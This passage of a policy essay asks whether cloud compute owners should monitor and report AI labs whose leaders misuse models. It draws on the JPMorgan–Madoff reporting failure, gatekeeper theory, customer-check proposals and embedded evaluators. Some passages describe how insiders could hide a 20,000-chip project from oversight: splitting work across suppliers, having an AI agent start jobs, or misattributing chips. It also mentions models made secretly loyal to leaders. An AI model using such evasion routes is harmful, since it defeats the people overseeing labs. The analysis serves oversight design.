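The London compliance officer who sent the British report phoned the head of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme in New York, failed to reach him, and did not try anyone else in his department. A colleague sent the analyst's memo to a senior compliance officer in New York, along with papers showing that Madoff was a long-standing client. That officer discussed the matter with colleagues in a hallway but did not alert the anti-money-laundering staff. One of those colleagues found two articles from 2001 that questioned Madoff's returns. The officer later said that because the articles were old, he thought regulators had probably already looked into the concerns.

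Regulators had received detailed warnings about Madoff and failed to find the fraud. The officer's reasoning was understandable, but a client can go unchecked if every company assumes that someone else has done the checking.

Greed does not fully explain the bank's silence. Its global head of equities told compliance staff that Madoff was not an important client to him, and he supported any necessary disclosure to American or British regulators. In a statement quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan to Pay More Than $2 Billion for Madoff Oversight Failure* (2014), the bank said it "could have done a better job pulling together various pieces of information". Prosecutors still charged it with wilfully failing to report.

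A US report in late October might not have saved much money. The bank could also have met the ordinary 30-day deadline after most of the $3 billion had gone. Reports in 1998 or 2007 would have left more time to investigate, though the other bank's report in 1996 did not stop Madoff. A 30-day deadline would also be too slow to stop the lab leaders in the earlier example, who need 20,000 chips for only 30 days.

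### What silence cost the bank

JPMorgan paid $2.05 billion in government penalties, made up of $1.7 billion to the Justice Department, for Madoff's victims, and $350 million to its main banking regulator. FinCEN's *JPMorgan Admits Violation of the Bank Secrecy Act for Failed Madoff Oversight* (2014) explains that the $1.7 billion also covered a $461 million fine. According to ABF Journal, the bank also agreed to pay $325 million to the trustee recovering money for the victims, and another $218 million.

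Prosecutors accused no individual executives of wrongdoing (Associated Press, 2014). A former Treasury official quoted by Lincoln Daily News complained that no employee would be held personally accountable. Shareholders bore the $2.05 billion penalty, so it may have done less to change the behaviour of the people who could have filed the report than penalties on individuals would have.

That amount is just above the $2 billion penalty that, in the model, would make an owner with a 5% suspicion send even a useless enquiry. But the model assumes the government always finds out when an owner stays silent. If it found out only half the time, the same penalty would be enough only for an owner with a suspicion of about 10%.

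JPMorgan's suspicion was much stronger than that, and filing a report would have cost it almost nothing. The model can't explain why the bank didn't file one, because it assumes a company is a single person who knows everything the staff know.

### How useful the reports are

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Brokers, casinos and money-transfer companies file these reports, as well as banks. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.2 million in calendar year 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

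Suspicious activity reports help more often with existing investigations than with starting new ones. The main suspect appeared in such a report in nearly 80% of the US tax agency's criminal investigations, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a report of any kind under the Bank Secrecy Act (IRS, 2026). The 80% figure may overstate what banks discovered themselves, because a bank sometimes files a report only after investigators have asked it about a client.

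Investigators appear to use a small share of suspicious activity reports, judging by the FBI's figures. FinCEN counts about 20,000 reports, 0.4% of the year's total, that named people under investigation in five FBI programmes on subjects such as complex financial crime and public corruption. The useful share is presumably higher, since hundreds of other agencies can search the reports. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said the data helped them find new leads, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the survey less useful.

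Banks complain that their reports disappear into a "black hole" and bring little feedback, according to *After FinCEN leak, banks want more help from regulators*. Critics also accuse banks of filing defensively, to protect themselves even when they suspect little. Banks have an incentive to do this because they risk a penalty if they stay silent and are protected from lawsuits if they report needlessly. Defensive reports are hard to count because no bank would label one that way. *Winning the AML Intelligence War with Public Private Partnerships*, by the law firm White & Case, finds that banks file more reports than ever but that the system doesn't appear substantially more effective.

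*Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) finds that banks under more pressure to make profits adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. Cloud companies competing for a lab's next order might be similarly tempted to promise not to ask many questions.

A reporting system for AI labs would be less likely to produce more reports than the authorities could read. If compute owners filed one report a week on each of a dozen labs, the authorities would receive 624 a year and could read them all. It would be harder for them to learn anything from a report with no detail except that 20,000 chips were doing unexplained work.

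### Kraakman's gatekeepers

In announcing the charges, the head of the FBI's New York office called bankers, traders and compliance officers "the gatekeepers of the financial industry". The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, uses the term for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant who won't sign false accounts is an example. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for making gatekeepers liable if they fail to act, which are roughly these:

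1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties for the wrongdoers can't deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The threat of prison probably deters most lab employees from stealing model weights. It would do much less to deter leaders who expected to control the courts by the time anyone caught them, and it can't deter misuse that breaks no law. The worst insider misuse therefore meets Kraakman's condition that penalties on wrongdoers fail to deter them.

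Compute owners also have too little reason of their own to police misuse. Amazon would want to stop someone stealing from Anthropic, but it could profit if Anthropic's leaders secretly copied a rival's research. JPMorgan's behaviour shows that even a company that believes its client is a fraud may protect only itself, which the bank could do by withdrawing its money.

Reliability is the weakest point, because a customer turned away by one company may be able to move to another. When the other bank closed Madoff's account in 1996, he moved all his business to JPMorgan and the circular transfers grew. A lab could not quickly replace a million chips, but one with several suppliers could probably find 20,000 elsewhere. Banks can reduce this problem by warning each other, since a US law lets them share suspicions about money laundering and terrorism. About 65,000 of the reports filed in fiscal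 2025 mentioned such sharing. Compute owners have no similar arrangement, and their contracts generally forbid them to discuss a customer's affairs with a competitor. If OpenAI broke CoreWeave's rules, CoreWeave could not even refuse to serve it without breaching their contract.

The cost of detection depends on what a cloud company has to find. JPMorgan hired 8,000 people in 2014 alone to comply better with anti-money-laundering laws, according to Gadinis. A cloud company has only a few frontier labs to watch, so a small team could review their business records cheaply. But those records rarely show why a lab is running a job, and a cloud company that opened the lab's content to find out could lose other customers' trust.

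Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent third parties. If a compute owner wrongly cut off a lab, everyone who relied on the lab's models would suffer. A duty to report avoids most of this harm because the service keeps running. Zittrain explains that Kraakman distinguished a "whistleblower", who alerts the authorities, from a "bouncer", who turns wrongdoers away, and a "chaperone", who monitors and influences a client over a long relationship. Compute owners are better suited to being whistleblowers than bouncers, because they will seldom have enough evidence to justify cutting off a lab.

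Even then, lawmakers would have to justify the duty. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the punishment of individuals and companies deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives, which is very hard to establish. This objection is weaker for leaders whom ordinary punishment can't deter, but it does apply to the engineer who mines cryptocurrency.

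### Where a cloud company differs from a bank

A bank sees its clients' transactions. JPMorgan could see who paid money into Madoff's main account and where it went next. None of it went to buy the shares he had promised his investors, or to other brokers who might have bought them. An investigator who compared the account with Madoff's claims would have had good evidence of fraud. A compute owner sees only the equivalent of the account's size and how busy it is. It doesn't see the questions that a lab's leaders ask their model, because those are customer content.

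Banks have also had decades to learn what financial crime looks like. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN published 12 advisories, alerts and similar documents describing how criminals move money. No regulator has a comparable collection of cases in which a lab's leaders misused its models. JPMorgan's software flagged accounts that behaved differently from their peers, and the group that served Madoff had 200–250 broker-dealer clients. A cloud company hosts only a few large labs to compare, and their use of computing changes so quickly that last year's pattern is a poor guide to what is normal.

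Unlike Amazon and Google, banks seldom own a tenth of a client. JPMorgan had money at risk with Madoff, but withdrew nearly 80% of it in about ten weeks. Afterwards, one desk held a contract that would pay $5 million if a Madoff feeder fund collapsed. Amazon could not quietly sell $161 billion of Anthropic shares before deciding whether to report Anthropic's leaders, so it would have much more to lose than JPMorgan did if the report became public.

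### Suspicion in one office, the account in another

Several parts of JPMorgan had reasons to worry about Madoff, but none of their staff put the facts together. Knowledge could be divided in much the same way inside a cloud company:

| At JPMorgan | What staff knew | Likely counterpart at a compute owner |
|---|---|---|
| Private bank | Madoff and a client were sending money in circles | Support engineers who receive odd requests from a lab |
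| London trading desk | His returns looked too good to be true | The team that manages the owner's shares in the lab |
| Account manager in New York | He was an old client with a good name | The lab's account manager |
| Anti-money-laundering staff | Software had flagged his account twice | Security staff who watch network traffic |

The account manager wrongly believed that Madoff used the account for rent and other routine expenses and that it held tens of millions of dollars. It actually held billions. He kept certifying that the client met the bank's standards because nobody had told him anything bad about Madoff.

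In January 2007, the bank's software raised an alert when $757 million arrived in Madoff's account in one day, 27 times the recent daily average. The investigators tried to open the client's file and got an error message. They looked at Madoff's website and closed the alert, noting that the transactions did not appear unusual for the account. A few months later, the London traders met resistance from Madoff. If the investigators had spoken to them, they would have had good reason to reopen the alert.

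Cloud companies keep information from passing between teams partly on purpose. Anthropic would not want Google's security staff to tell the developers of Gemini how it trains Claude, and the people who manage Google's Anthropic shares could face insider-trading charges if they traded on what they learned from Google's data centres. Banks face legal barriers too. American Banker's *Why Can't Banks Talk to Foreign Partners on AML Threats* criticises rules that generally stop US banks from sharing suspicious activity reports with foreign affiliates. But those rules restrict what a US bank sends abroad, so they don't explain why London's suspicions never reached the right people in New York.

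Dividing knowledge among employees does not always protect a company from liability. In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court held that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. Other courts have been reluctant to apply this rule to fraud, where they usually want at least one person who knew enough to be at fault.

Appointing someone to receive concerns would help, but JPMorgan already had an executive responsible for its anti-money-laundering programme, and when staff in London tried to tell him, their attempt ended with one unanswered call. The first criminal charge against the bank was that it lacked adequate procedures for passing such information between departments and countries. At a cloud company, a support engineer might hear that a lab's chief executive wants a private network, a capacity planner might see 20,000 chips move to a new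 project, and the investment team might learn that the lab's board has not approved a new project. Each could reasonably do nothing unless the company required all three to tell the same small team, which would also need access to the lab's business records.

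## Proposals to make compute owners watch and report

Most proposals to make compute owners watch the labs they host borrow from banking law, even though JPMorgan had a legal duty to report Madoff and failed to do so. In the model of the owner's decision, a proposal can give the owner better evidence (q), raise the expected penalty for silence (P), reduce what the owner gains from misuse (G), reduce what the owner loses by acting (C), or raise the chance that acting stops the misuse (s).

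| Proposal | What it changes for the owner | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Records of large customers and checks on them | q | Leaders can call almost anything research |
| Limits on owning shares in labs | G, and part of C | Labs need the money |
| Labs disclose how they use their compute | q | A rival may learn trade secrets |
| A duty to report, with legal protection | P rises and C falls | False alarms |
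| Protected channels for the owner's staff | P, because silence is more likely to come out | Staff may leak customers' secrets |
| A named contact on the lab's board | C falls and s rises | Directors may side with the chief executive |

### Four roles for compute owners

Heim and colleagues want compute owners to take on four roles. As securers, they would protect models from theft. As record keepers, they would log who used how much compute. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether customers are doing what they declared. As enforcers, they would slow down or cut off customers that break the rules. Cloud companies already do much of the securing and record keeping for their own reasons.

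President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have required compute owners to identify only their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues proposed building on the order by having owners identify American developers of frontier models too, so that the government could compare a lab's report of a large training run with its supplier's records. The federal reporting requirement ended when the order was revoked in January 2025. Even while the order was in force, Heim and colleagues expected their proposal to need new laws from Congress, because the emergency powers behind the customer checks covered only foreigners.

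To protect customers' privacy, an owner could contact the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Heim and colleagues mostly have in mind violations such as an unreported training run or a missing licence. A chief executive who used a properly reported model for a private political campaign would commit neither violation. To catch such misuse, the law would also have to require labs to set rules on who may use their models internally, and for what.

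### Regulating the owners

Heim and colleagues suggest licensing compute owners, inspecting them without warning and protecting whistleblowers, to keep owners with close financial ties to a lab from helping it cheat. In the longer term, they want rules like those that keep banks sound, to ensure owners are independent enough of their customers. An owner that broke the rules could lose its licence or its access to the newest chips. Regulators could also use antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. Where a lab runs its own data centres, as Google does, government inspectors might have to do the checking.

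A limit on shareholdings would reduce G directly. If Amazon could own only 5% of Anthropic, misuse that raised the share price by 10% would earn it about $5.5 billion instead of $16 billion. Amazon would also lose less if a public report pushed the price down. But it would have less reason to guard against theft of Anthropic's models, because its loss from a 10% fall would shrink by the same amount. The limit would also deprive labs of a major source of funding, and it would not change the rent.

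### Checking who the customer is

Egan and Heim (2023) describe the customer checks in more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The checks would apply to any customer using at least as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. The compute owner would collect the names of the customer's directors, senior managers and board members, details of the people who control the customer, and a short account of what the compute is for. It would then watch for use that did not match that account, and report customers that fit a high-risk profile set by the government.

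Most of the suggested risk factors concern foreign powers, such as being on a sanctions list or having strong links to a country of concern. Hardly any would apply to an American lab, unless it suddenly asked for far more compute than a leading model needs. The stated purpose of the compute would not help much if the lab wrote only "research". For insider misuse, the most useful item may be the list of board members, because the compute owner could contact them if it distrusted the chief executive.

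Egan and Heim draw two lessons from banking. First, US regulators barely enforced the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. That fine was tiny compared with the billions in the model, so a modest P that owners expect to be enforced may work better than a huge one that they don't. Second, customers learned to split large cash deposits to stay under the reporting limit. A lab could split its work among several cloud companies in the same way.

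Proposals since the executive order ended go further in some respects:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would oblige owners by law to report suspicious activity, and to log all use of large-scale compute under the identity of each user.
- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have owners tell the Commerce Department or accredited auditors twice a year how much compute each customer had used.
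- *Beyond Training* extends identity checks to the everyday use of models sold through cloud platforms, with logs that regulators could inspect.

With logs tied to individuals, an owner could see who started a job, though leaders could avoid this by having a subordinate or an AI agent start it. Such logs would also worsen the conflict between customer checks and privacy rules, which *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* reports as an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

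The twice-yearly totals would not reveal the misuse in the 20,000-chip example. A million H100s running at 34% of their peak perform about 5.3 × 10^27 operations in half a year. The group's month of work is 0.3% of that, and the total would not change if the chips would otherwise have been doing other work. The logs in *Beyond Training* would not show the misuse either, because they cover only models used through a cloud platform.

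### Disclosing how a lab uses its compute

Forethought puts the first duty on the labs. It wants them to share information about what their models can do and how they use their compute, and to give several independent parties access to the models so that no small group has them to itself. It also wants security strong enough to stop a lab's own senior executives from bypassing the safeguards.

A lab could be required to state each month how many chips each large project used and who approved it. The owner could check the statement against its own records of machine assignments and network traffic. If the owner had assigned a million chips and the statement covered only 980,000, the lab would have to explain the other 20,000. Leaders could attribute those chips to a legitimate project, but they would then have made a false statement, perhaps with the help of employees who knew it was false.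 Evidence of a lie would raise q far more than an odd pattern of power use would.

Forethought concedes that a leader trying to seize power might remove many of the safeguards it proposes along the way. It has more confidence in those that a lab can't remove alone, such as government oversight. A lab can easily stop making a voluntary disclosure, but if it stopped making one required by law or a hosting contract, the gap would at least be visible.

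The trade-secret objection is strong here. A list of projects and chip numbers would show Google which ideas Anthropic is investing in most heavily, and Google could use that to plan Gemini. Anthropic already counts compute and training information among the things it can't publish. Using an outside auditor would solve most of the problem. The owner would give the auditor its machine assignments, the lab would give the auditor its project list, and neither would see the other's records. The auditor would tell the owner only if the totals didn't match.

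### A duty to report, and the problem of false alarms

A reporting duty would have to apply whenever the owner had "reason to suspect" misuse, as it does for banks, so that owners could not avoid the duty by not looking. The law would also have to protect owners that report in good faith, keep the report secret from the customer, add an exception to the Stored Communications Act, and set a deadline much shorter than the 30 days banks get.

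The legal protection should cover only the report itself. An owner that filed a report and then built the suspects a private network should still be liable for the network. Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a related point about labs in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm.

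False alarms could make the duty useless. Suppose a dozen labs each run 100 large jobs a month, and the owners' software wrongly flags 5% of them, the error rate that worried Heim and colleagues. That makes 720 false alarms a year. If one job a year is real misuse and the software catches it, only 1 alarm in 721 would be right. At those odds, L + P − G would have to exceed $72 billion to justify the $0.1 billion enquiry assumed earlier.

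But most of that $0.1 billion was for legal advice and ill will. If the law required every owner to ask about every flagged job, a lab would have no reason to take offence, and a question might cost $10,000 in staff time. The threshold would fall to about $7 million, and all 720 false alarms would cost the owners about $7 million in total. An owner would send a report only if the lab didn't answer or its answer didn't match the owner's records.

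Routine questions would also reduce the risk of warning the suspects, because a lab that answers five a month learns little from a sixth. If the owner asked only when it was worried, any question would reveal its concern.

### Protecting the owner's own staff

Microsoft now has an internal channel for employees who are worried about how its technology is used. A law could also protect cloud staff who report concerns outside the company, by forbidding their employer to punish them and giving them an agency to contact. Egan and Heim point to a 2022 US law that increased rewards for reporting breaches of anti-money-laundering rules.

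A law protecting employees who report would raise the chance that a company's silence is discovered, without raising the penalty. If Amazon thought that chance was 10%, a $2 billion penalty would have an expected cost of $200 million. If protected staff raised the chance to 50%, the expected cost would be $1 billion. Employees also lack some of the company's conflicts of interest, though many own some of its shares.

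The protection would need limits. Engineers see only fragments of what a customer is doing, and some will dislike a customer's politics or hope to hurt a competitor. Customers could also reasonably object if any technician could pass their records to a newspaper. If the protection covered only reports made to a named agency, and only those based on business records or on something the employee came across in ordinary work, staff could still report misuse but would not be encouraged to search customers' files.

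### A name on the lab's board

The contract between the owner and the lab could name a director who doesn't work for the lab and let the owner take concerns to that person, with the relevant business records attached. This would not require any new law. The contract could also state that a message sent in good faith does not breach confidentiality, and give the director a few days to reply. At Anthropic, a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could take this role instead.

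Such a clause would lower C, because the owner would be using an agreed procedure instead of accusing its customer. It would also raise s. Suppose the misuse would leave the owner $10 billion worse off overall, the owner faces no penalty for staying silent, and it thinks there is a 5% chance that the misuse is happening. An enquiry that costs $0.1 billion is then worth sending only if it has more than a 20% chance of stopping the misuse. A letter to a director who can demand the logs may well meet that threshold, while a letter to the suspects probably would not.

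The named director could be a friend of the chief executive, or could ask the chief executive for an explanation and accept it. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved GPT-4 test in India. Naming two directors would be safer than naming one. A lab with enough bargaining power could also refuse the clause, but refusing would look odd because the clause reveals no trade secrets and gives the owner no right to switch anything off.

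### Nadella's insider risks

Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), advises companies in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* to treat advanced AI models as they would a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He says they should limit what a model can reach, keep tamper-proof records of what it does, and make sure an authorised person can stop it mid-task. He sums this up as the need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

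In this essay, Nadella treats the model as the insider and the company using it as the one to protect. He does not discuss executives who misuse a lab's models, or what a cloud company should do if it suspects them. His emergency brake would not help against such executives, because at a lab they would be the authorised people.

Nadella's advice could still limit the damage that insiders do. A government office that assumed any model might be compromised would be better protected against one that a lab's leaders had made secretly loyal to themselves. Nadella also argues that no model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence used to judge it. The same argument applies to a chief executive who runs a project and controls its logs. Microsoft has some independent evidence about any lab it hosts, in its bills and machine assignments, but Nadella does not suggest using it to check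 on the lab's leaders.

### Evaluators inside the labs

A government or a lab could give the job to someone else instead of strengthening the owner's incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier lab let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with nearly as much access as an employee. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In November, he included the use of such evaluators among five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

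Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. In October it gave six employees of the evaluator METR desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It kept the right to require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

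Evaluators inside a lab can see things a compute owner can't, because they can read documents, question models and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the gravest risks arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before release and before ordinary outside tests begin. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it has a financial interest in the argument, but insider misuse would also happen during internal use.

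Evaluators should also have fewer conflicts of interest than a lab's cloud provider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, so they would not meet this condition.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. The last reason matters most for insider misuse, because the suspects could dismiss the evaluators, though their departure would at least warn everyone else. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

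The SAFE AI Act would make some of the evaluators government employees, whom a lab could not dismiss. Three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), and a discussion draft followed. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House wants frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors much sooner, by 31 December.

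| | Compute owner | Evaluators invited by the lab | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they read customer content? | Normally not | Yes, as far as the lab allows | Yes, as far as the law allows |
| Do they gain if the lab prospers? | Yes, through rent and often shares | Possibly, if the lab pays them | No |
| Can the lab's leaders remove them? | Only by moving the machines | Yes | No |
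| Can they stop a project? | Yes, by cutting off the lab | No | Only through the regulator |

Evaluators would still need the compute owner's records, because they can examine only the projects they know about, and the lab's leaders could leave one off the list. The owner knows how many machines the lab has. If the evaluators could account for only 980,000 of a million chips, they could ask to see the other 20,000. For this check, the owner would only have to send a regular list of machines to people who could read the logs, without having to suspect anyone or interpret any signals itself.

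### Customers that move elsewhere

A compute owner that asks labs more questions than its competitors do may lose business. A legal duty on all compute owners would remove that problem within one country, because a lab would face the same questions from every supplier. The duty would also have to cover labs' own data centres, as Egan and Heim suggest, or labs would have an incentive to build their own to avoid it.

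Leaders could still split a small project among several companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer refused by one company can do this, or go abroad. Owners could detect it by sharing their records, but Egan and Heim point out that antitrust law may forbid competitors from doing so. They want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. A regulator that collected the records itself would avoid this problem.

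Oversight is harder to extend to foreign data centres. Heim and colleagues consider limiting sales of the best chips to countries that adopt similar oversight, but warn that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in making chips.

### A lever for governments

Any system that lets compute owners restrain a lab can also let a government restrain the lab through those owners. Heim and colleagues warn that states would have strong incentives to misuse what they learned. They note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Forethought's scenarios include heads of state as well as lab executives, so a tool for restraining executives could help a president who wanted the models.

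The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how such pressure might work. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors. Taken literally, his statement would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose models ran on their machines.

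The formal designation in March was narrower, and all three companies said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence. Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, although a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

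The cloud companies had commercial and legal reasons to resist, and nothing obliged them to cut Anthropic off from its machines. If the law had required compute owners to act as enforcers when the government ordered it, they might have had no choice. A duty to report is less dangerous, especially if the reports go to an agency that the president can't easily direct and only a judge can order a shutdown. But an administration in a dispute with a lab could still use reports of unexplained night-time computing as a pretext for an investigation, even if every job was legitimate.
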